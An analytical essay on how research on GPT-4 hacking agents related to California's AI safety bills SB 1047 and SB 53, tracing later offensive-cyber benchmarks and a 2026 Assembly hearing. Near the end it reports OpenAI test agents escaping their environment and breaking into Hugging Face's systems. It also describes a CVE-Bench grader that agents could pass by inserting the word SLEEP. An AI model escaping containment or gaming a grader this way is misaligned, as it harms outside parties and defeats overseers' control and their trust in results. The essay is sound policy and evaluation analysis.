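SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against several kinds of disaster, including cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million in damage. While legislators considered the bill, news sites reported that GPT-4 could hack by itself. Yet two detailed committee analyses of the bill and two public letters from academics who supported it name none of the three Illinois papers. In 2025, an analysis of a follow-up bill, SB 53, claimed that AI could find and exploit flaws autonomously, but it cited the *International AI Safety Report*, so any influence the papers had on it was indirect.

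### Did the papers prompt the bill?

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The one-day paper followed two months later and the agent-teams paper four months later, so neither can have prompted the bill. The website paper came out in the same month as the bill but is very unlikely to have influenced it. The bill provided for a new state office, a public computing cluster and a system of safety certificates, and Wiener could hardly have drafted all this so soon after the paper appeared.

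Much of the background to the bill dates from 2023. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its hearing on 2 April, discusses two open letters from that year. One called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the other warned that AI might cause human extinction. The bill also used the same computing-power threshold as President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

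The Senate analysis appeared too early to cite the one-day paper, but the papers could still have influenced later versions of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared the next analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), for a hearing on 18 June, two months after the 87% figure had made headlines. The analysis explains each of the main amendments without mentioning hacking agents.

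### The harm and the models that the bill covered

Under the March text, developers had to consider whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use it to cause one of several listed harms. These included at least $500 million of damage "through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", and the same amount of damage by a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human. The June text added mass casualties to both clauses. It defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on physical or economic security, public health or safety in the state.

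The bill applied only to "covered models", which in March meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or which could be expected to perform as well as such a model. By June a new model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. Wiener told the Senate committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold. GPT-4, which Fang and colleagues had used in nearly all their successful attacks, would therefore almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

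In his statement in the Senate analysis, Wiener said safety testing suggested that current models "do not yet possess hazardous capabilities" but showed warning signs about much larger ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether "ChatGPT4" could cause a critical harm and answered, "Possible, but unlikely." It gave no source, but a careful reader of the one-day paper could have reached the same judgement.

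### From 15 flaws to $500 million

An attacker who wanted to use the agent from the one-day paper to cut off a city's water supply would first have to find a water company running software with a known, unpatched flaw. Fang and colleagues did not test this step, because they installed the vulnerable software themselves and told the agent where it was. The agent would then have to break in. In the sandbox, 40% of its attempts succeeded, but nobody was monitoring for the attempts that failed.

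An agent that breaks in will probably control a website or other web software, since most of the 15 flaws were in such software. The pumps probably run on different systems. To reach them, an intruder has to work out how the company's networks connect, get past further defences and remain unnoticed. None of the three papers measured this stage. The attacker must also know how to disable the equipment, and the losses must reach $500 million before the company restores the supply.

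The one-day paper mentions one costly real attack, in which people rather than AI agents used a form of ACIDRain to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. That is a tenth of the amount in the bill, and a cryptocurrency exchange might not count as critical infrastructure.

The June text allowed damage to add up "over multiple related incidents", so an attacker could in principle also reach $500 million in damage by breaking into many systems and doing a little damage to each. This route depends less on abilities the researchers did not test. If each break-in caused $10,000 of damage, the attacker would need 50,000 of them. At the paper's estimate of $8.80 per successful exploit, the OpenAI fees would come to $440,000, which would not be much of an obstacle. But the attacker would have to find 50,000 pieces of critical infrastructure with flaws that the agent could exploit, and OpenAI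 would have to overlook what the account was doing. The papers contain no estimate of how many such targets exist.

The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill and was behind the 2023 call for a pause, called the $500 million damage threshold "remarkably high" in a letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted. It thought developers would find that amount extremely hard to assess in preliminary tests, and it wanted them to deal with any model that could help attack critical infrastructure, whatever the likely damage. The Illinois results support the point about testing, because a success rate on 15 flaws cannot be converted into a dollar estimate of damage without many guesses about the targets. The June text nevertheless kept the threshold.

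### What would the model have added?

In March, the bill counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Rohlf had made a similar point in February, when he objected that the website paper did not compare GPT-4 with existing hacking tools. There is no sign that he and the drafters knew of each other's work, but anyone using an experiment as evidence under this clause would have needed the comparison he wanted.

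The one-day paper tested two scanners for comparison, which was only part of the evidence needed to show what the agent added. Rohlf found public exploits for most of the flaws. If a moderately skilled person could have copied those exploits, the agent had saved some labour but had not made a difficult attack possible.

The Assembly committee thought the March wording excused too much. It wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". Wiener and the bill's sponsors had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the June text excluded harms from information a model outputs if that information is "otherwise publicly accessible". The committee called this imperfect too, and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

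The June change would have mattered for an agent like the one in the one-day paper. The new exclusion would cover a chatbot that repeats a published exploit, because it only outputs public information, but arguably not an agent that also runs the exploit against a company's server. Under the March wording, the developer could have argued that the attack was nearly as easy without the agent. Rohlf's suspicion that the agent had looked up its attacks would therefore have been more useful to a developer in March than in June.

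### Testing a model or testing an agent

The June text also required developers to explain how their tests took account of "post-training modifications", which included giving a model "access to tools or data" and combining it with other software. Fang and colleagues at Illinois had made broadly these modifications to turn GPT-4 into an agent, and had measured their effect.

The website paper contained a good argument for such a rule, since GPT-4 had done far worse without the six hacking documents and the detailed prompt. A developer who tested the model without them could have concluded in good faith that it was a poor hacker, and a customer could have proved the developer wrong within days. I think this was the most useful result in the three papers for a legislator, because it concerns how to test a model and does not depend on whether 15 flaws are a fair sample.

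Neither committee used the website paper. The March text already referred to modifications by "third-party experts", so the drafters had seen the problem by then, and the similarity to the paper is not evidence that they had read it.

The same result exposes a weakness in the bill's threshold, which depended mainly on the computing power used in training. Better documents, a better prompt or a team of agents can improve a model's hacking without further training. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill was "equating model size to risk", and the effect of the documents and prompt partly supports that complaint. The coalition also argued that smaller models could present much greater risks than large ones, but the weaker models in the Illinois tests failed almost completely.

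### "Speculative fiction"

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill in a letter quoted in the Senate analysis. It wrote that the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". It said that these scenarios had "no basis in reality", and that developers would have to prevent "every conceivable harm", including harms by third parties who used their models.

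The coalition made a more practical objection, arguing that developers could not rule out dangerous capabilities before training a model because they had to train it to test it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill only asked developers to determine whether they could rule these capabilities out, and allowed them to proceed with safeguards if they could not. The Assembly committee later agreed that the provision was confusing and proposed removing it.

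The Senate committee cited experts in response to the charge that the risks were fictional. It pointed to the 2023 statement on extinction, which the heads of several AI companies had signed, and quoted the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in support of the bill. This showed that some people who understood AI took the risks seriously. It was weaker evidence that the risks were real, since experts can be wrong about the future and the statement does not mention hacking.

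The website paper could have filled part of the gap. It had been public for more than a month, and it showed that a model, once started, could break into a website without human guidance, so a machine that attacks computer systems was not purely imaginary. But Chamber of Progress could easily have replied that almost all the successful attacks were on websites the researchers had built themselves. Repeating the paper's claim about "concrete harm" would have made that reply even easier.

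The Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that new demonstrations "within this past week" had shown agents writing code and taking "hundreds of independent actions without human oversight". It did not name the demonstrations, but the website paper is a poor match, because even its SQL union attack took only 44 actions on average. The center also quoted METR, an organisation that had tested early versions of models for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR said that developers now needed to check whether systems more capable than GPT-4 could replicate autonomously or cause catastrophic harm. Wiener's own statement also argued for testing the next generation of models, with GPT-4 as the starting point.

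### Duties before proof

Supporters also argued that legislators should not wait for proof. Both committees quoted the Center for New American Security, a think tank, which warned that "waiting to regulate frontier AI systems until concrete harms materialize" would almost certainly mean regulating too late. On this view, the bill is meant to prevent the first $500 million cyberattack, so the fact that none has happened is no objection to it.

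On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made the same case to the governor and legislative leaders in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They warned that people could misuse AI "to attack critical infrastructure", and that autonomous agents increased the danger. They acknowledged that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but considered them probable and serious enough to justify safety testing. They thought some of these risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades".

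The professors also told investors who dismissed the bill as science fiction that if the risks were not real, companies should not mind being accountable for them. I don't find this convincing, because a company would have to pay for tests, audits and lawyers even if no disaster ever came. Their better argument was that these costs would be modest for a company that could spend over $100 million on training a model, and that many large developers had already promised to do much of the work voluntarily.

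A longer letter, *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, by Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024), lists a cyberattack on critical infrastructure among the harms for which a developer could be liable. Its signatories differed on the risks but agreed that the governor should sign the bill. They rejected the argument that science needed to advance before the state required any evaluations or safeguards, and pointed out that developers were already evaluating their models. They also said that a developer would be liable only if the attacker could not have done the same harm with a search engine, a weaker model or public information. Anyone who cited the one-day paper in support of the bill would have had to address that condition.

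Neither letter names any of the Illinois papers in its text, though the online versions could cite them through links. Bengio, at least, had reason to know of the research, because he had led the group whose interim report cited the website paper in May. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an opinion article for Fortune that Wiener's office had helped to arrange, Bengio (2024) argued that companies should not "grade their own homework", but he did not mention any hacking study.

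The bill's supporters may not have needed to cite a study. An argument for acting before there is proof does not depend on an 87% success rate, and citing a sandbox experiment with a model outside the bill's scope would have given opponents something to criticize. This is a guess, since none of the supporters explains the omission.

The academics' letter lists no signatories from the University of Illinois. Kang had told Adams in the spring that he hoped his work would inform policymakers' decisions, but his absence from a voluntary list is weak evidence of his opinion of the bill.

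### What could the open models' failures prove?

The failure of the open models was probably the Illinois result most relevant to the dispute over SB 1047. In the one-day paper, eight open-source models exploited none of the 15 flaws, even when given the descriptions. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, lets anyone run and modify a copy. Opponents feared that the bill would discourage such releases by making developers liable for what strangers did with the copies.

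A defender of open release could have argued from these findings that the models available for download in early 2024 were useless to a hacker. Only GPT-4 succeeded, and OpenAI could monitor how customers used it and close their accounts. On this view, restricting open models would have heavily burdened researchers and small companies without stopping any attacks of this kind.

Opponents of open release could have cited the same scores. A company can try to stop these attacks while it controls the only models capable of them, but once an equally capable model is openly released, nobody can recall the copies. The next generation of open models might also succeed where the current one scored 0%. In the one-day paper, GPT-3.5 had failed too, while its successor, GPT-4, exploited 13 flaws.

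The first argument seems to me stronger as a reason not to regulate existing models, and the second as a reason to test future models before release. SB 1047 would not have covered the existing models. If the largest models of the time used about a tenth of the bill's computing threshold, the open models in the study must have been well below it.

By the Wilson formula, a score of zero out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20%, even if one treats the flaws as a random sample. Better software might also have helped the models that scored zero, which had trouble using tools.

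In their letters, the supporters discussed open models without citing any hacking results. Russell and colleagues stressed that nobody can take back a released model and wanted developers to weigh that before releasing a more powerful one. Bengio's example of harm was an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images. This suited his purpose better than hacking because the harm was real and had come from an open model, whereas every open model in the Illinois tests had failed. I have not checked whether anyone else used those 0% scores in the wider dispute over open weights.

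### The veto and the second bill

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, quotes his reasons at length. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he worried that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

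The Illinois papers would not have satisfied him, because they provided little evidence of how quickly models were improving. The researchers also had not tested any models specialised for hacking, so their results did not show whether his worry about such models was justified.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, Wiener's new bill. It mainly required large developers to publish how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks, without setting a standard for them to meet. The second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), was written for a hearing on 11 September and described a narrower version, which Newsom signed later that month. The cyber provisions changed considerably during this process.

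| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Type of cyberattack | On critical infrastructure | Any that a model conducts or assists | Any that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
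| Can several attacks count together? | Yes, if related | Yes, if part of one scheme or course of conduct | Only within a single incident |
| Exclusion for public information | Yes | No | Yes |

The September version is closer to the Illinois experiments in one respect, because it made autonomy part of the definition of a covered cyberattack. It is unclear how much autonomy is required. The agents in the experiments ran without help, but a person had chosen the target and sometimes the method of attack. A court might regard those choices as meaningful human intervention, or it might consider only what happened after the agent started.

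In other respects, the gap between the experiments and the law grew. The required amount of damage doubled. It also now had to come from a single incident, so an attacker who broke into thousands of small systems one after another might no longer reach it.

### Where SB 53's claim about hacking came from

Both analyses of SB 53 contain a short passage on cyberattacks. According to this passage, AI can "autonomously detect and exploit vulnerabilities" and so lower the technical barriers for attackers, and criminals and state-sponsored groups can use such capabilities in large-scale attacks on targets such as power grids. A footnote cites page 72 of the *International AI Safety Report*.

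The most plausible path from the Illinois papers to a California bill is through the *International AI Safety Report*, whose discussion of cyber risks covered the agent-teams paper's subject and apparently the paper itself. But that discussion also drew on Google's Big Sleep, DARPA's competition and several sets of hacking exercises, any of which could support the committee's statement about detecting and exploiting flaws. The committee's footnote does not show which of these the committee meant, so it would be wrong to count the footnote as a citation of the Illinois research.

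The committee left some of the international report's caution out of its summary, such as the judgement that the cyber risks were still limited. It did write that only "some" frontier models had shown increasing proficiency, but its next sentences, about AI in general and attacks on power grids, could give legislators the impression that the remaining steps were small. Elsewhere in the July analysis, it wrote more modestly that people had tested agents "with some success" for tasks that included cyberattacks.

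The committee supported its claims about biological and chemical weapons with individual experiments. It described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and a 2022 study in which a modified drug-discovery system proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The one-day paper, with its single memorable percentage, would have suited this format. By July 2025, however, it was more than a year old and concerned a model that OpenAI had since surpassed, so a committee looking for current evidence had good reason to prefer a recent international review.

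### New York, Congress and the spoken record

The three papers may also have been cited in transcripts of the SB 1047 hearings, Wiener's own letters, the documents behind New York's RAISE Act (a later state law on the safety of large models) or testimony to the US Congress, none of which has been searched for them. Congress would be a sensible place to start, since Kang told Adams in 2024 that he had already spoken to congressional staff, though a private briefing might have left no public record.

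## Do later results make the 2024 headlines right?

Later results do not make the 2024 headlines right, although by 2026 some AI systems could do much of what they had claimed. TechSpot's headline, *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, was about GPT-4 in April 2024, and the abilities of newer models don't make it true. Later tests do support the researchers' expectation that better models would be better hackers.

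### A measurement and a prediction

The 87% from April 2024 is a measurement of one model, in one agent program, on 15 flaws whose descriptions it had been given.

Fang and colleagues also made, or at least implied, predictions. Their talk of a "scaling law" implied that more capable models would hack better. They expected automation to make attacks cheaper, and Kang saw nothing to stop attackers from using the agents on real zero-days.

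Only tests of 2026 systems can show what those systems can do. Good results would support the predictions made in 2024, but they would not change GPT-4's score of 87%. Similarly, a newspaper that reported in 1904 that aeroplanes could cross the Atlantic would have been wrong, even though Alcock and Brown flew across in 1919. Only new evidence about the original experiment, such as a record of the agent's web searches, could change how that score should be interpreted.

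The distinction also affects how fast the field seems to be moving. Someone who believes GPT-4 was already exploiting unknown flaws in April 2024 will see little progress in a model that does so in 2026.

### CVE-Bench

In March 2025, Kang and his colleagues published CVE-Bench, a larger test of the same kind of ability. It has 40 flaws, all rated critical, compared with two of the 15 in the April 2024 test. The group considered flaws published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept those it could reproduce in free, open-source web applications. Setting up each flaw and a working attack on it typically took five to 24 hours of work.

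The benchmark used a fixed period to avoid a biased sample. But Kang said in his talk on it that the group had removed about half of the flaws it found, either because they required something not publicly available or because the vulnerable version had disappeared. The set is therefore fairer than the April 2024 one but still favours flaws that a university laboratory can rebuild.

The agents ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. The group tried three agent programs, including its own agent team from June 2024 with the SQL injection tool sqlmap added. Each agent had up to 30 rounds of action per task and five attempts. In one condition it received the public description of the flaw, and in the other it received only the site's address, basic instructions and a list of eight goals. These included logging in as the administrator, reading a secret table in the database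 and making the site stop responding. Reaching any one goal counted as a success.

The paper's results and conclusion give the best scores as 13% without descriptions and 25% with them, but its introduction gives 13% as the best score with descriptions. Its abstract gives 13% without naming the condition, as does the abstract of the Kang group's conference version from July 2025. In his talk, Kang put the score without descriptions at about 10%. Of the 40 flaws in the set, 10% is four, 25% is ten, and 13% is presumably five, so the versions differ by a few flaws.

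Even 25% is far below 87%. The Wilson formula gives a range of about 14% to 40% for ten successes out of 40, and 62% to 96% for 13 out of 15, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The two tests also differed in the model, the agent software, the severity of the flaws and the definition of success, and the group did not report running its April 2024 agent on the new set. The low score therefore shows only that the 87% was a poor guide to how agents would do on other flaws, not that it was wrong.

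The descriptions also mattered less than they had in April 2024. One likely reason is that an agent did not have to exploit the flaw the researchers had in mind. In a payroll program, for example, the listed flaw was on one page, but an agent running on AutoGPT, a general-purpose program, broke in through an easier flaw in the login form. AutoGPT did better without the descriptions.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a flaw in how the original version of CVE-Bench checked for one type of SQL injection, in which the attacker makes the database pause. The grading program searched the database's log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request, even if the database did not pause. This led to an overestimate of 32.5%. If that is a relative figure, a true score of about 19% would have appeared as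 25%. Kang had explained the same problem in his talk in April 2025, with the example of someone who tries to log in under the name "sleep".

### A second 87%

In February 2026, OpenAI published its own results on CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, the same figure as in the 2024 headlines, but without descriptions of the vulnerabilities. The newer GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. Neither model could see the applications' source code. OpenAI averaged single attempts over three runs, instead of counting the best of five, to measure how consistently the models succeeded.

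The two 87% figures are easy to confuse, but the later one is much more impressive. GPT-4 needed a description of each flaw and up to five attempts to reach that rate on the 2024 set. Nearly two years later, a model reached it in one attempt, without descriptions, on a set of only critical flaws.

The new figure also calls for caution. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, because it had trouble transferring the rest to its own systems. It used version 1.0 of the benchmark, which may still have had the grading fault. The vulnerabilities had been public since the spring of 2024, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them, and OpenAI's experts considered them "relatively straightforward". In a later assessment of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI called CVE-Bench "only a limited measure of aggregate cyber risk" because it covers only web applications.

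Researchers outside the company got much lower scores with other models. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models with publicly available weights or interfaces on version 2.1 of CVE-Bench. The table below gives the scores of their basic agent before they applied their method for improving it.

| Test | Model | Flaws | Description given? | How success was counted | Success rate |
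|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-day paper, April 2024 | GPT-4 | 15 | Yes | Best of five | 87% |
| One-day paper, April 2024 | GPT-4 | 15 | No | Best of five | 7% |
| Kang and colleagues, March 2025 | GPT-4o | 40 | Yes | Best of five | Up to 25% (13% in the introduction) |
| Kang and colleagues, March 2025 | GPT-4o | 40 | No | Best of five | Up to 13% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 34 | No | Single attempt | 87% |
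| OpenAI, February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 34 | No | Single attempt | 90% |
| Fan and colleagues, May 2026 | Four other models | 40 | Yes | Single attempt | 16% to 26% |
| Fan and colleagues, May 2026 | Four other models | 40 | No | Single attempt | 13% to 18% |

"AI can exploit 87% of vulnerabilities" is still a poor general statement in 2026, as the table shows. Two groups tested models of about the same age on versions of the same benchmark. Without descriptions of the vulnerabilities, their best single-attempt scores were 90% and 18%. The models, the agent software and the grading all differed, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the gap.

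The results of Fan and colleagues bear on two of the expectations from 2024. All eight open-source models in the one-day paper had scored zero, even with descriptions, and their successors clearly do better. Fan and colleagues also ran the Illinois group's agent-team design on the new models. Without descriptions, and counting the best of four attempts, the team beat the basic single agent with all four models. The largest gap was 35% to about 20%, with a model called Kimi-K2.5. With descriptions, the team won with only two of the four. That fits the purpose for which Fang and colleagues had designed the team. (The team and the single agent had different limits on their number of steps, so the comparison isn't exact.)

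Some known flaws remained too hard for publicly available models. *ExploitBench* (2026) covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The models had the patch for each flaw, which shows a skilled attacker where the weakness was, but none of the eight publicly available models could reliably get far enough to escape V8's own protective barrier. These flaws were published and had fixes, like most or all of the 15 in the April 2024 study, but V8 is much harder to attack than the software in that study.

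### Thirty-two steps

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the AI Security Institute in April 2026, tested a stage that all three Illinois papers had left out. Anthropic, the model's developer, had given it only to selected organisations. The institute put the model into a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. It estimated that a human would need 20 hours to do this.

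Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Mythos Preview had access to the network from the start, whereas the agents at Illinois had to break in, so the test's result can't confirm or refute those of the 2024 experiments. But in 2024 there was little evidence that a model could manage the longer stage of an attack that follows a break-in.

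The institute said that its network had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network, but the institute could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems there, so the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability to attack the equipment itself.

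The test may understate what Mythos Preview can do. The model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, and the institute expected it to do better with a higher limit.

Three successes in ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval is about 11% to 60%, and it applies only to repeated attempts on this one network. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The interval for that result is about 31% to 83%, so luck could account for part of the apparent doubling. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before. Cooling Tower is also closer to the attacks on infrastructure that SB 1047 was meant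 to prevent.

### Did the caveats survive this time?

The institute's main caveat reached at least some readers. Quinn's story for the technology site DIGIT, *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, opened by reporting that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Few journalists featured the 7% result so prominently in 2024. The line under Quinn's headline slightly understates the model's ability, because it describes Mythos Preview as struggling with "real-world attack chains". The attacks were simulated, and the model had done better at them than any other model.

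Shah's story for the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News quoted the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, so readers could see that the model often failed. The phrase "87% of the time" had hidden this from readers. The institute made the failures easier to report by writing plainly "3 out of its 10 attempts", where Fang and colleagues had written "pass at 5". But two stories from smaller outlets can't show how the press as a whole handled the test.

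Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview because some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Their argument is a fair warning against treating benchmark results as forecasts of disaster, but it is weaker evidence about ability, since a model may be capable of attacks that its developer blocks or that nobody has yet asked it to attempt.

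### The August 2026 hearing

On 10 August 2026, two committees of the California State Assembly held a joint hearing on advanced AI and computer security. One was the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had analysed SB 1047 and SB 53. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), does not include the 87% figure, and none of its 12 footnotes cites an Illinois paper.

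The evidence in the background paper is much newer. It comes mainly from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview's findings, OpenAI's account of a July incident, a Politico article about that incident, and the AI Security Institute's test. In the July incident, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

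The background paper describes the flaws that Mythos Preview found as "previously unknown". Here the phrase has its ordinary meaning, whereas the flaws used in June 2024 were published ones with their descriptions removed. One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, for 27 years. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a headline saying that AI can find and exploit zero-days would be justified for Mythos Preview.

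The committees' staff were wrong about who had established this, though. They wrote that the model had exploited unknown flaws in "every major operating system" and "every major web browser", and their footnote credits the AI Security Institute, a government tester. The institute's post describes Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously in controlled tests, but it names no operating systems or browsers. An Anthropic employee made the claim at the hearing, and the company, which developed the model, is its likely source.

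The staff also left out the results of the institute's 32-step test and their caveats. A legislator who read only the background paper would not learn that the institute had tested the model on networks without defenders. In January 2025, Bengio's group had also left out an important qualification when it summarised the agent-teams paper. Newer evidence does not prevent such errors, because they occur when someone shortens the source.

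### How the hearing remembered 2024

In CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that two years earlier the company's model had "scored close to zero" on its cyber tests. The AI Security Institute similarly wrote in April that the best models of two years before "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

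This is almost the opposite of the 2024 headlines. The institute's remark is a little harsh, since the best models had done well on its own high-school challenges in April 2024. But neither the remark nor those results fit the story that GPT-4 was already breaking into systems through unknown flaws.

Guru also told the committees that "finding vulnerabilities is no longer the hard part" and that the hard part was fixing them quickly enough. If she is right, the best models have largely overcome the difficulty that kept GPT-4 at 7% in April 2024. She has an interest in the claim because her company offers such models to defenders, but OpenAI's results on CVE-Bench without descriptions also suggest it is true.

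Guru cited figures from the security company Mandiant on how quickly attackers begin to exploit a newly discovered flaw. The average time fell from about two months in 2018 to about five days in 2023, before any of the Illinois papers appeared. She said AI had not started this trend but would accelerate it. The AI Security Institute still advises organisations first to install security updates regularly, as Kang recommended in 2024. But Guru said attacks often begin before a patch exists.

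### "Hypothetical" concerns

The attack on Hugging Face also reopened the argument about SB 1047. In August 2024, eight members of Congress from California had written to Governor Newsom about the bill. After the attack, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they had called the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Wiener told the site, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," and said he had heard the same risks described as science fiction.

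How far he is right depends on what the members of Congress meant by "hypothetical". If they meant that no AI system had yet attacked a company on its own, they were correct in 2024, and the Illinois experiments did not contradict them. If they meant that no such attack was likely for many years, the attack counts heavily against them, because it came less than two years after the veto. It involved a real company's systems, so it is far stronger evidence for Wiener's side than any sandbox test his supporters could have cited in 2024.

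But SB 1047 was mainly concerned with mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and Mission Local reports neither from the incident. Wiener believes the bill would have covered it anyway, through "multiple state pathways". He may have meant the bill's requirements for yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, which would have applied before any disaster.

Nathan Calvin, of the policy group Encode AI, said more modestly that California could have begun to set up mandatory audits and require measures against this sort of incident. A former OpenAI employee thought the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed the problem in time. But Mission Local points out that after the attack OpenAI chose which investigators to admit and limited what they could examine, which mandatory audits might have prevented.

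Two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told the site that they did not regret doing so. Khanna argued that regulation should come from the federal government. The attack is not evidence against this objection to a state law. Most of the letter's other signers declined to comment or did not respond. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53 in 2025 and that the law "was designed to be updated".

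State officials said SB 53 did not apply to the attack. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said at the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The dispute in California had therefore moved from whether an AI system might attack someone by itself to how serious an attack must be before a company has to report it.

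None of the people Mission Local quoted mentions the Illinois papers, and neither does the press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. In it, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called on AI companies to slow down together until safety research caught up, and described the behaviour of OpenAI's agents as a "warning shot". The release credits Wiener with SB 53 but does not mention SB 1047. It does mention a law Illinois passed in 2026 to require outside safety auditors, one of the provisions California lost when SB 1047 was vetoed.
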